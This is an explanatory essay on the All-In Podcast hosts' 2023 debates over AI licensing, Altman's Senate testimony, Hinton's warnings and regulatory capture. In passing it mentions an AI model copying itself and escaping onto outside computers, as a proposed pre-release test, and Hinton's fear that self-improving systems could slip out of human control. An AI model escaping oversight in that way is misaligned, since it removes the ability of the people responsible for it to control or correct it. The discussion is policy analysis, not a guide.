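# The All-In Podcast on Hinton, Altman's Senate testimony and regulatory capture, April to September 2023

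## The podcast, Hinton's departure and Altman's proposal

The All-In Podcast is an American talk show about technology, business and politics. Four investors, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, started it in 2020. In spring 2023 they began arguing on air about whether the US government should approve powerful AI systems before companies release them, as it does with drugs. Two events in May added to the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist whose research underlies today's AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Two weeks later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that companies should need a government license to build the most powerful AI models. Palihapitiya had already called for an approval body in April. Sacks took Altman's request as an attempt to protect OpenAI's lead.

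### The hosts

All four hosts had made money in technology companies before they had an audience. Calacanis sold a network of blogs to AOL and was an early investor in Uber. Palihapitiya ran user growth at Facebook and then founded the investment firm Social Capital. Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer, sold the workplace network Yammer to Microsoft and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. Friedberg worked at Google in its early years, sold a farm-data company to Monsanto and went on to run The Production Board, which starts and funds science businesses.

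As venture investors, the hosts had a financial interest in the question. They bought stakes in young companies and profited if those companies grew large, so a rule that made it harder to challenge an incumbent such as OpenAI or Google could cost them money. Sacks would accuse Altman of having the opposite interest. Neither interest establishes who was right, and the hosts disagreed among themselves despite their similar work.

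Calacanis also knew Altman personally. In Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, of a May 2024 interview on the show, he recalls meeting Altman almost 20 years earlier. Both later joined the first class of "scouts" at Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that gave them money to invest in startups. Altman put some of his into the payments company Stripe, and Calacanis invested in Uber.

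By 2023 the show had influence in Silicon Valley beyond the hosts' own investments. The Information, a technology news outlet, described it as a hit that had turned four venture capitalists into famous influencers, and said they represented "an important branch of Silicon Valley power brokers". The hosts refused to be interviewed for that profile and told the outlet that the podcast would speak for itself. In May 2023 they had just interviewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and were taking registrations for their own conference in September.

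### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was 75 and had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, mathematical models that roughly mimic the brain and learn from large amounts of data. ChatGPT and its competitors are neural networks. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks.

Hinton's departure became public on May 1, 2023, in an interview with the New York Times. He said he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. His most immediate worry, as Prakash reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023), was that easily made fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true. He also expected AI to take over drudge work and perhaps much more, and he could not see how to stop "bad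 actors" from using it for harm.

These worries stemmed from a change of mind about timing. In March Hinton had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less. He also said computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves, and that people would then have the problem of controlling them. *Geoff Hinton Leaves Google, Google and OpenAI Have “No Moat”*, an episode of The Artificial Intelligence Show podcast, relayed his remark to MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to it. He told The New Yorker he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

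These fears call for different rules. People with bad intentions can use any capable model that is free to download, so a permit for the largest developers does little to stop them unless it also governs what those developers give away. The fear of losing control is about the largest and newest systems. Hinton said companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. But he had not signed the March 2023 open letter in which thousands of people called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

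Hinton told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, and he did not accuse it of misconduct. He expected it to be more careful than Microsoft with AI products. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him for a decade of contributions and promised a "responsible approach". Hinton's resignation is therefore weak evidence that any one company was behaving badly. It mattered because a man with his record thought the whole field was moving faster than its ability to control what it built, and had given up his post to say so.

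Within days, both Musk and the White House had sought Hinton's advice, according to *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023). Other researchers thought the alarm excessive, as *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on May 3. It is not established what the All-In hosts thought of Hinton. The May 12 and May 19 episodes both had segments on AI regulation, but his name does not appear in the published notes for the first (All-In, 2023) or the second, *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (All-In, 2023).

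### What Altman asked for

Altman testified on May 16 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Earlier that month he had discussed AI with the president and vice president, and the evening before the hearing he had dinner with dozens of members of Congress. Several of them told CNBC they were impressed, according to O'Brien (2023) in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said at the hearing that he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

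Altman's written proposal is more modest than the one that made the news. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test these models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. A broad group of experts and organizations would write the safety standards and update them as the technology changed. He also suggested that governments consider some form of international oversight. In the statement, he did not request a new agency or propose exempting startups or open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

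Registration requires a company to tell the government about a model, while licensing requires it to wait for permission. In writing, Altman left Congress free to choose registration, the lighter rule, but he did not mention it at the hearing.

Another witness, Gary Marcus, proposed a new AI agency at the hearing before Altman did. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus told Durbin that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a license too, and whether a new agency should issue it. Altman said yes to both, and agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to take a license away.

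When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman put the pieces together:

- a new agency to license work on models above a set level of capability, with the power to revoke a license;
- safety standards in the form of tests that a model must pass before release, for example a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, to check whether the model meets the standards.

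Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman answered that he loved his current job. He also said he held no equity in OpenAI.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on the threshold above which a model would need a license. Altman said the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Congress could set a figure and change it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples were a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but a capability may become apparent only once the model exists, which is a problem for a license that is supposed to cover development.

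Altman's first example is hard to reconcile with his statement to Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for what models could do in 2023. He wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most mental work. Marcus had already pointed the senators to a study, not then peer-reviewed, in which existing language models shifted their users' opinions, so a threshold at "influence" might have covered products already on the market.

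Altman was more definite about whom any new law should spare. He told Ossoff that it should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers at a smaller scale, though they might still need some rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman named two. Regulation might slow American industry until China or another country moved ahead, and it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

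That protects a startup that stays small, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI at the leading edge would cross the threshold and need the license. Altman expected few such companies in any case, because of the cost of training. He told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had both benefits and dangers, one benefit being that the government would have fewer to watch.

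### The other two witnesses

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry's methods, wanted more than Altman did. He asked for a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA), in which a company would have to show before wide release that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release, and public money for safety research. He usually tied the need for outside review to audience size, saying that someone outside the company should examine a product before it reaches 100 million people. But he also wanted an outside check on Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets a language model use the internet and source code with little supervision. Altman's exemption might well have covered Auto-GPT.

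Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed regulating the technology itself. She proposed "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the most dangerous, and requires disclosure to users and impact assessments for high-risk uses. She said she did not think the country needed a new agency, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. When pressed, she told Graham that some tools might need a license and accepted Booker's suggestion that a specialized agency might prove useful later. But IBM had come to argue against the kind of rule OpenAI was requesting, so the hearing does not show an industry united behind licensing.

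### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to shape its regulation for its own benefit rather than the public's. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly to their advantage. He argued that an industry with enough political power will use the state to keep new competitors out.

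On Stigler's view, the scene that surprised Durbin was not very strange, because an incumbent may well ask for regulation if its competitors would find the rules harder to meet. But Stigler's thesis describes a tendency and cannot by itself show that a particular proposal is self-serving. Showing that requires looking at what the rule would cost and who could afford to pay.

Marcus and two senators raised this worry at the hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Marcus named regulatory capture as a danger of the agency he supported. He said the government might appear to act while the burden of compliance kept out "the little players". Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. Senator Josh Hawley said instead that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and he preferred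 to give people harmed by AI a clear right to sue. Protecting an agency from industry influence would answer Hawley's complaint but not Marcus's, because the expense of complying with a rule can shut out small companies even if every official who enforces it is honest.

Three days after the hearing, the All-In hosts spent about 37 of an episode's 88 minutes on the testimony and what followed from it, according to the timings in the show's notes. They covered it in two segments, and the notes for the longer one begin with "Regulatory capture angle".

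## The case for an approval body, and doubts that it could work

The hosts began arguing about an approval body a month before Altman testified, in an episode released on April 14, 2023. They spent about 35 minutes on the question, according to the episode's published timings (All-In, 2023). Auto-GPT, the open-source program Marcus later mentioned to the senators, had prompted the discussion. It takes a goal, breaks it into tasks and adds new tasks as it finishes old ones, writing its own requests to a language model instead of relying on a user to type each one, as ChatGPT does. Sacks said a friend had used it to plan the venue, schedule and budget for a wine tasting with room for children to play.

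All four hosts thought the field was moving very fast, but they disagreed about what that meant for regulation. Friedberg said regulators would struggle to set standards because "we don't even know what we have here yet". Palihapitiya, who saw breakthroughs arriving every few days, thought that pace was why Washington had to start talking about rules.

### Palihapitiya's proposal

Palihapitiya had already made his case in a tweet, which Calacanis read out on the show. Companies need the FDA's approval to sell new drugs, while the Federal Aviation Administration reviews new aircraft and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews new securities. Palihapitiya argued that AI would affect society as broadly as any of these and needed its own oversight body, and that the FDA's process was the best one to adapt.

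Palihapitiya filled in the details during the discussion, according to an automatic transcript of All-In's *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update*. A developer would submit a model or agent, and the agency would run it in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the rest of the internet, to see what it tried to do. Trained specialists, some with doctorates, would design the tests and decide whether the model was fit for release. The government would then force the companies that supply computing power to keep unapproved systems off their machines. Palihapitiya had done something similar at Facebook, where his team ran outside developers' code in a sandbox before allowing it onto the platform. Apple and Google review phone apps in much the same way.

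Palihapitiya also thought the FDA was more flexible than its critics acknowledged. Some of its routes to approval take years, but an emergency authorization can take days. Chemists can make any compound they like in a laboratory and need the agency's approval only to sell it. He wanted to treat software the same way, leaving people free to experiment but checking what they released to the public.

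Facebook is an imperfect precedent because it owned its platform and could block any app it disliked, whereas nobody owns the internet. To control access, the government would have to rely on many private companies, some of them abroad.

Palihapitiya wanted a new agency because he expected old laws to fail. His example was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996, before social media existed, and it generally protects websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. Palihapitiya complained that politicians had been unable to replace it with a law suited to social media, so the Supreme Court would have to decide how it applied to modern platforms. He predicted the same for AI. The Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission would stretch an existing law to cover it, the dispute would reach the Supreme Court, and the justices would end up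 making technology policy, though he thought they were the last people who should.

At the time, the Court had a Section 230 case before it, *Gonzalez v. Google*, about videos that YouTube recommended to its users. It disposed of the case on May 18 without ruling on Section 230. Palihapitiya had feared that the justices would rewrite the law. They did not, but they left the 1996 text in force and the question open, which was much of his complaint.

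This is a reasonable argument for having specialists write the rules, but a weaker one for making companies wait for permission, because Congress could instead create an expert agency that only demands information or orders recalls. A new agency also wouldn't keep AI out of the courts, since a company could sue if the agency refused approval.

### Friedberg on enforcement

Friedberg called regulating what software people can write "a near impossible task". He accepted that a government could set conditions on selling a product, but argued that people can write and run software anywhere. Developers who disliked American rules could leave the country, taking the economic benefit with them. He later added that the world's more than 180 countries had struggled to coordinate on finance and climate change and would not all regulate AI together.

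Palihapitiya replied that they did not need to. The United States has the FDA, and Europe, Canada, Japan and China have their own drug regulators, whose rules overlap a good deal. He expected AI regulation to develop the same way. However, customs officers can seize drugs at a border, while a model can be downloaded from abroad or stay there and answer requests remotely.

Palihapitiya and Friedberg then discussed where a government could intervene. Palihapitiya pointed out that an agent like Auto-GPT is useful because it reaches other services over the internet, and that somebody hosts those services. People could still run models privately, he said. Friedberg answered that someone with bad intentions would set up their own servers instead of renting Amazon's, disguise their location, or work from a country with no rules. Palihapitiya said the United States would then learn to block traffic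 from foreign addresses whose oversight it did not trust.

That reply supported much of Friedberg's argument. He said this kind of regulation could only end in monitoring and firewalls across the open internet, because a model can run on any server as long as it can exchange data. Traffic from an unapproved agent may look like any other traffic, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary communication.

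Still, a rule can be worth having even if some people evade it, as drug laws are. In April 2023 Auto-GPT relied on OpenAI's models, which ran on servers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could cut off a user. Checking a handful of companies would have covered most of the strongest systems then available. Friedberg objected that GPT-4 was by some estimates only a few terabytes, small enough to copy onto a hard drive. But OpenAI had not released the file, so copying it would have required stealing it. His objection applied much better to models whose developers gave them away.

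Friedberg proposed punishing harmful acts instead of regulating the tools. Breaking into a computer or stealing personal data is already a crime, whatever program the criminal uses. People can forge letters in Microsoft Word and fake financial statements in Excel, he said, and the law punishes the forger. He also suspected that some of the demand for regulation came from wealthy people afraid of losing what they had.

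Another host asked him what law would deal with ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT whose creator had told it to destroy humanity. Sacks considered it a joke. Palihapitiya thought it naive to dismiss such programs, because someone with no technical skill could use them to attempt attacks that had always required an expert, including attacks on aircraft. Prosecution would come only after a crash, so whether Friedberg's approach is enough depends on how large the harm could be. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster, and a court can order the money repaid. The law can do much less about an irreversible disaster, or a culprit in a country that will not extradite them.

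### What a model would have to pass

Sacks thought regulation was premature because the other hosts were describing harms from systems more powerful than any that existed, though he did not rule it out forever. He also asked how an agency would decide what to approve. The FDA can use double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug, to find out whether a drug helps or hurts, but AI had no test that everyone accepted. He said the program that had planned his friend's wine tasting was harmless in that use and in nearly every other, so a reviewer would have to speculate about the rare person who might misuse it.

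Palihapitiya called the idea that no one could test AI "laughable". He said drug trials are less standardized than Sacks supposed, because each company negotiates with the FDA over its endpoints, the results that will count as success, and an AI developer could do the same. He bet that if the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both had to agree that a model was sound, they would find a systematic way to check. Sacks warned that bringing a drug to market costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than two founders in a garage could afford. Palihapitiya replied that drug trials are expensive because they involve hundreds or thousands of people of different ages and backgrounds, whereas testing an agent in a sandboxed copy of the internet might take weeks. He admitted that this would slow some small developers down, but thought the worst outcomes were bad enough to justify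 it.

Each of them was partly right. A double-blind trial exists largely to keep people's expectations from distorting the result, and software has no expectations, so the lack of an exact equivalent matters little. A sandbox can also show whether a model will carry out a particular harmful task when asked. Sacks's question about the wine-tasting program is harder to answer because a drug treats a named condition, while a general-purpose model is used for whatever its users think of, including things no examiner tried.

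Researchers who later studied the idea met the same difficulty. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), which came out of a discussion among experts, listed the lack of consensus on what counts as efficacy in AI among its main points. It described an "FDA for AI" as a blunt metaphor, better suited to some parts of the industry than others. But it also credited the approval process with making companies produce information that outsiders would otherwise never see, a benefit neither host had dwelt on. The institute thought AI urgently needed that. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, concluded that approval regulation would be a poor fit for the risks of the most advanced models if governments applied it in a simple way. Neither work supports copying the FDA or shows that testing before release is impossible. By July 2026, according to Axios'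 *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the newest models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had both received a government go-ahead before wide release.

Sacks also objected that approval would favor the politically connected. For the time being, he preferred to trust the companies. He said OpenAI had a safety team that tried to detect and stop misuse, and that it was appropriate for the large AI companies to put guardrails on their tools. This position was awkward for him because he also said "trust and safety" had in the past been a euphemism for censorship. Asked whether he trusted OpenAI, he said he didn't on censorship, but he believed it was policing misuse.

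He also expected the police to get better tools. He recalled that critics had dismissed Bitcoin as money for criminals, and that the firm Chainalysis then learned to trace payments and helped investigators catch criminals. This is a fair example of a defense catching up with a threat, but one of the hosts said the work of Chainalysis and similar firms took almost a decade, and Palihapitiya was worried about a technology that changed every week. Company guardrails also have the weakness that Friedberg found in government approval, because a safety team can watch only the models its company hosts.

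### Calacanis's middle position

Calacanis said he had not expected to defend Palihapitiya's argument. He compared the open internet to a public road. You can build a car without brakes or seatbelts and drive it on your own land, but a car on the highway has to meet National Highway Traffic Safety Administration standards. He was also more worried than Sacks about the harm existing tools could do, especially through fraud. Criminals were already stealing passwords and money through fake websites, and he thought AI could let them do it on a far larger scale.

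Yet he did not want a government agency to step in first. He argued that industries are regulated either from outside, as with drugs and cars, or by themselves, as when Hollywood created its own film ratings. He wanted AI companies to regulate themselves immediately so that the government would not need to impose heavier rules. Sacks said much the same about guardrails, and the two argued on air over who had brought up self-regulation first.

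The car analogy fits this middle position better than Calacanis suggested. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards. The agency does not approve each model before it goes on sale, but it can test cars afterward and force a recall. A similar system for AI would have official standards and penalties without requiring approval before release. Somebody would still have to write the standards, though, and Sacks argued that nobody yet knew what they should be.

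Film ratings are a less helpful precedent, because a ratings board can watch a whole film but no one can examine everything a model might produce. Cinemas also help by checking ages at the door, whereas a hobbyist who posts an agent online has no studio or cinema to answer to. Self-regulation would have worked best on OpenAI, Google and the few others whose models most people used. The idea lasted, though, and StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* records that in July 2026 the hosts were discussing a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modeled on the one through which American brokerages police themselves.

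### The nuclear comparison

On May 12 the hosts returned to regulation for about five minutes. Vice President Harris had just met the heads of leading AI companies, and Altman had suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. According to Summify's *Google enters AI wars, Druck's warning, Trump crushes CNN & more*, the hosts discussed the case for monitoring a technology that might threaten human survival and the worry about regulatory capture. The nuclear comparison came up again a week later, after the hearing. The notes that All-In (2023) published for that episode link to an article about Warren Buffett likening AI to the atom bomb.

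An international inspectorate would at least address Friedberg's objection about borders, which Palihapitiya's separate national agencies did not. But the IAEA can do its job partly because uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and possible to measure. A trained model is a file that can be copied without anything going missing. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the large stock of specialized chips needed to train the biggest models. Those chips are expensive and sit in data centers that inspectors could visit, which favors the part of Palihapitiya's plan that works through the companies that own the computers.

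### Smaller and cheaper models

According to All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential* (2023), Palihapitiya still supported thoughtful oversight in the May 19 episode, after Altman's testimony, while Sacks called Altman's proposal regulatory capture. Friedberg said models were getting smaller and spreading, which would make them steadily harder to regulate. This gave him a better example for his case than a stolen copy of GPT-4.

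The episode's notes link to one of these, MPT-7B, which the startup MosaicML had released two weeks earlier for anyone to download and use commercially. It had about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, had 175 billion. MosaicML said it had trained MPT-7B in nine and a half days for about $200,000, an amount a young company could raise from a single investor.

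All-In Predictions' *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential* (2025) credits Friedberg with the argument that there was no easy way to audit models, and that there certainly would not be one in five or ten years, once models had moved to "the edge of the network", meaning people's own devices. By then users would also be changing them every day. Summify's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential* records a comparison with auditing every upgrade to Linux, a free operating system that many programmers modify. Approving a model once would mean little if thousands of people could then alter it.

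This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every model, but a smaller one for Altman's licensing threshold. MPT-7B would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, so nobody would have needed to track the copies. However, Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* pointed out that a threshold could let weaker or more specialized systems escape adequate oversight while drawing less public attention.

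The trend Friedberg described would also make the threshold harder to maintain. If training keeps getting cheaper, a model that only OpenAI could afford one year may be within a startup's budget a few years later. If regulators define the threshold by capability, they would then have to license many more developers, including some that give their models away. If they define it by compute, dangerous models could fall below it unless Congress kept lowering the figure, and lowering it would bring in the smaller developers Altman said he wanted to spare.

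## Sacks's argument that licensing would protect the leading companies

Sacks argued against government approval twice in spring 2023, in response to different proposals. In April, Palihapitiya proposed an approval body that would test agents like Auto-GPT as well as the models behind them. Sacks replied that software had advanced so quickly because of permissionless innovation, the freedom to build and release a product without asking the government first. In the transcript of the All-In Podcast's *E124*, he credits this freedom with driving the economy's progress over the previous 25 years. He argued that an approval process would send developers to Washington, where "the big donors" would get their projects through and "the next Mark Zuckerberg", working in a dorm room, would not know how to compete.

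Sacks thought Palihapitiya's comparison with drug companies' negotiations at the FDA proved his point. He said a college dropout would have to learn to negotiate too, and the talks would become "a game of political connections". In the week of Altman's hearing, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* raised the related concern that officials could punish products whose politics they disliked. The free-market advocacy group gave the example of a chatbot from a conservative search engine.

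In April, Sacks criticized the idea of an agency and the insiders who would know how to use it to their advantage, but he praised OpenAI's efforts to police misuse. By the May 19 episode, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Sacks now criticized the company. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *E129* (2023), he said Altman had gone straight for the end game, which was regulatory capture, though this third-party summary may not give his exact words. Summify's *E129* also reports that some people interpreted the license as a way to secure OpenAI's lead.

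The chess metaphor suggests that companies normally seek state protection late, once they are large and slowing down. OpenAI had a clear lead, but ChatGPT had been out for only six months (Fortune, 2025). Asking for licensing so early fits Sacks's interpretation, since a lead is most worth protecting before competitors close the gap. It fits Altman's explanation equally well, because someone who expects dangerous models within a few years would want the rules in place before they arrive.

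The two proposals would also have hurt different people. The dorm-room founder was a good objection to Palihapitiya's plan, which would have covered an agent built by a student. Altman's license probably would not have covered a student who built on another company's model or trained a small one. No student could have afforded to train a rival to GPT-4, which Altman had said cost more than $100 million to train. His license would more likely have hurt a well-funded challenger that could afford to train a model near the frontier but lacked OpenAI's revenue, lawyers or contacts in Congress.

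### How a license could protect OpenAI

A license could hold back such a challenger even if Altman was sincere in his testimony, most directly by imposing fixed costs. Writing safety reports, paying auditors and employing people to deal with the agency cost much the same however many customers a company has, so the expense is a greater burden for a small company. Americans for Prosperity argued that such costs discourage entrepreneurs from entering a market and leave fewer companies in control of it. More capable models need more tests, so testing costs are not wholly fixed, which reduces the small company's disadvantage somewhat.

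The leading companies would probably also help write the rules. An agency needs advice from people who have built frontier models, and in 2023 most of them worked for a handful of companies. Palihapitiya's idea of having OpenAI and DeepMind agree on a test might well have produced a good test, but it would have let the two leaders decide what their competitors had to pass. This could give the leaders an advantage even if nobody cheated. If the agency adopts OpenAI's existing safety checks as its standard, OpenAI has already paid for them, while a company that works differently has to rebuild its process.

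Licensing would also delay new models, because every licensed developer would have to wait for approval. OpenAI could keep selling its old model in the meantime, but a startup with nothing on the market would have to live on its investors' money.

Open-source developers that give their models away would also have no direct sales from which to recover the cost of a license. They cannot monitor how people use their copies or recall those copies, so a license that required either would effectively ban open release. Meta, which released its Llama 2 model for download in July 2023, could easily have afforded a license but could not have met such a condition. Revoking a license would also probably achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded the model.

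### The same license cost for a small and a large model

Nobody could measure these effects in 2023 because no licensing rule had been written. If a license cost a hypothetical $2 million per model in staff time, audits and legal fees, it would cost ten times the roughly $200,000 that MosaicML reported spending to train MPT-7B. It would add less than 2% to the cost of training GPT-4.

Now suppose the rule exempts any model that costs less than $10 million to train. Altman suggested a threshold based on compute, which training cost roughly tracks. The table includes a hypothetical startup that spends $20 million on training.

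| Model | Training cost | License cost as a share of training cost, no exemption | The same, with models under $10 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | about $200,000 | about 1,000% | 0% |
| Imaginary startup's model | $20 million | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | over $100 million | under 2% | under 2% |

The exemption helps MPT-7B but not the startup, which still pays five times as large a share as OpenAI. It also creates a jump at the threshold, because a developer who spends $9.9 million on training pays nothing for a license, while one who spends $10 million pays an extra 20%. Americans for Prosperity made this complaint about Altman's proposal, arguing that a startup would have a reason to stay below an arbitrary size even if its product was better. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the threshold at $100 million. Every licensed developer would then pay 2% or less, which is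 unlikely to stop anyone who can raise $100 million.

Delay could easily cost more than the license. If the imaginary startup spends $1.5 million a month on salaries and computers, a six-month review costs it $9 million. Raising the threshold would not help a company that has already crossed it, but a deadline for the agency's decision would. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against licensing every model. If only the largest models need a license, his argument depends much less on the fee than on how long the agency takes, who writes its tests and what it demands of open-source developers.

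### Gurley's talk at the All-In Summit

Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early backer of Uber, gave the best-known version of the argument in September 2023, at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles. He named his talk "2,851 Miles" after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reported that the audience shouted "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" at Gurley's instruction. Gurley quoted Stigler's thesis and supported it mostly with cases from his own career.

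One example was city wi-fi. Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose equipment could cover a downtown area with a wireless signal, and Gurley said hundreds of mayors were excited about offering free internet access. He said that in Philadelphia's case, the telecom companies Verizon and Comcast lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for bills that protected their position, and that similar rules soon spread to other states.

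His other examples included the Telecommunications Act of 1996, electronic health records and Covid antigen tests. Congress passed the 1996 act to open telephone service to competition, but within about a decade most of the regional phone companies had merged into two companies, AT&T and Verizon. The government paid doctors to adopt certified health records software, which helped the companies whose products could get certified. German supermarkets were already selling home Covid tests in March 2021, when the FDA had authorized very few for sale without a prescription.

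Turning to AI, Gurley showed a New York Times headline about Altman's Senate testimony on the screen. "Sam's just getting started," he told the audience. He found it frightening that the companies hurrying to meet the government were also spreading a negative message about open-source models. He thought they did so because open-source models were their biggest threat.

Some evidence supports that motive. Mollman cites a March 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been wrong to share its work openly. Sutskever believed that releasing very powerful models openly would be unwise, but he said that safety was not yet as strong a reason for secrecy as competition. This explains why OpenAI kept its own models closed, but not what laws it wanted for other developers' models.

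Gurley's cases show that established companies do use government to keep competitors out, and that a rule with a public purpose can end up helping those companies. They don't show how often this happens, because he chose only cases where regulation had gone wrong. In the wi-fi case, he was also an investor on the losing side. Philadelphia is a weaker example than it sounds, because the city got an exemption from the Pennsylvania law and went ahead with a network run by the internet provider EarthLink, which abandoned it in 2008 after attracting too few customers.

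Most of the cases also differ from what Altman proposed. The Pennsylvania law restricted a particular kind of competitor and required no safety test, while the health records program was a subsidy. The Covid tests come closest, because the FDA had to authorize each product before sale. They are an awkward example for Palihapitiya, because the FDA used the emergency route he had praised and home kits still came slowly. The delay does not prove that the agency was captured, since caution, a shortage of staff or strict accuracy standards could also have caused it.

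Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, reported that other investors joined Gurley on stage after his talk and joked about government code reviews and about product managers flying to Washington to get new features approved. Altman had proposed nothing like this. The jokes fit the plan of Palihapitiya, one of the conference's hosts, better.

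### Replies from Altman and Blank

Altman had already addressed this charge when he assured the senators about small startups and open-source developers. He could not guarantee an exemption, because Congress would write the rule and officials would enforce it. Offering one also posed little risk to OpenAI, because companies below the threshold were not competing with it to build the most powerful models. Still, the worked example suggests that an exemption would matter a great deal to a company like MosaicML, whatever Altman's reasons for offering it.

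Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches and writes about building startups, gave a different answer in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, though he agreed with Gurley that capture is real and strangles new companies. He suspected that the AI incumbents had gone to Congress to lock in their lead. He compared them to AT&T, which argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly, won the government's agreement and kept its position for 63 years.

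Gurley had closed by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. Blank thought that lesson was bad advice for a startup in a regulated market. In his view, such a company should work out who influences whom, plan its lobbying from the first day and choose investors who know how to deal with regulatory disputes. Big technology companies had learned to do this, and spent $124 million on lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2020 election. Blank's examples of startups that had beaten hostile rules were Airbnb, Tesla, SpaceX and Uber, where Gurley had been a board member.

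If Blank is right, Sacks was too pessimistic about what a founder can learn, but Blank's examples offer limited reassurance. Uber and Airbnb often started operating in a city and fought over the rules later, once they had customers who would defend them. Blank lists asking for forgiveness instead of permission as one of a startup's choices, but requiring a license before release removes that choice. All four companies also raised large sums, which Sacks's founder in a dorm room lacks. Blank adds that in overcoming the rules they built "impenetrable moats" around their own businesses, so a startup that learns to win in Washington may become the next incumbent.

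### The investors' own stake

Mollman noted that the people making the capture argument also had money at stake. Lazzaro was blunter, writing that these investors had "a vested interest in letting AI run wild", and pointed out that Benchmark described itself as focused on AI startups. Gurley and the hosts were asking people to discount Altman's testimony because OpenAI stood to gain, and by that standard people should discount their argument too.

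Sacks has faced this objection most directly. By 2025 he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the New York Times examined hundreds of his investments, most made through Craft Ventures. Fortune (2025) reported the newspaper's conclusion that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from the government job, which Sacks denied. The finding concerns his conduct in office and does not establish why he opposed licensing two years earlier, before he took the job.

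The hosts' financial interests also don't reliably predict what they believed. In the All-In Podcast transcript from April 2023, Palihapitiya says AI agents will let tiny teams build products that once required whole companies. He thought his next fund might need only $50 million, compared with $1 billion for his first, and he wanted to finance "hundreds of one person teams" to compete with large software companies. Yet in the same conversation he called for an approval process for agents, which would have slowed those teams.

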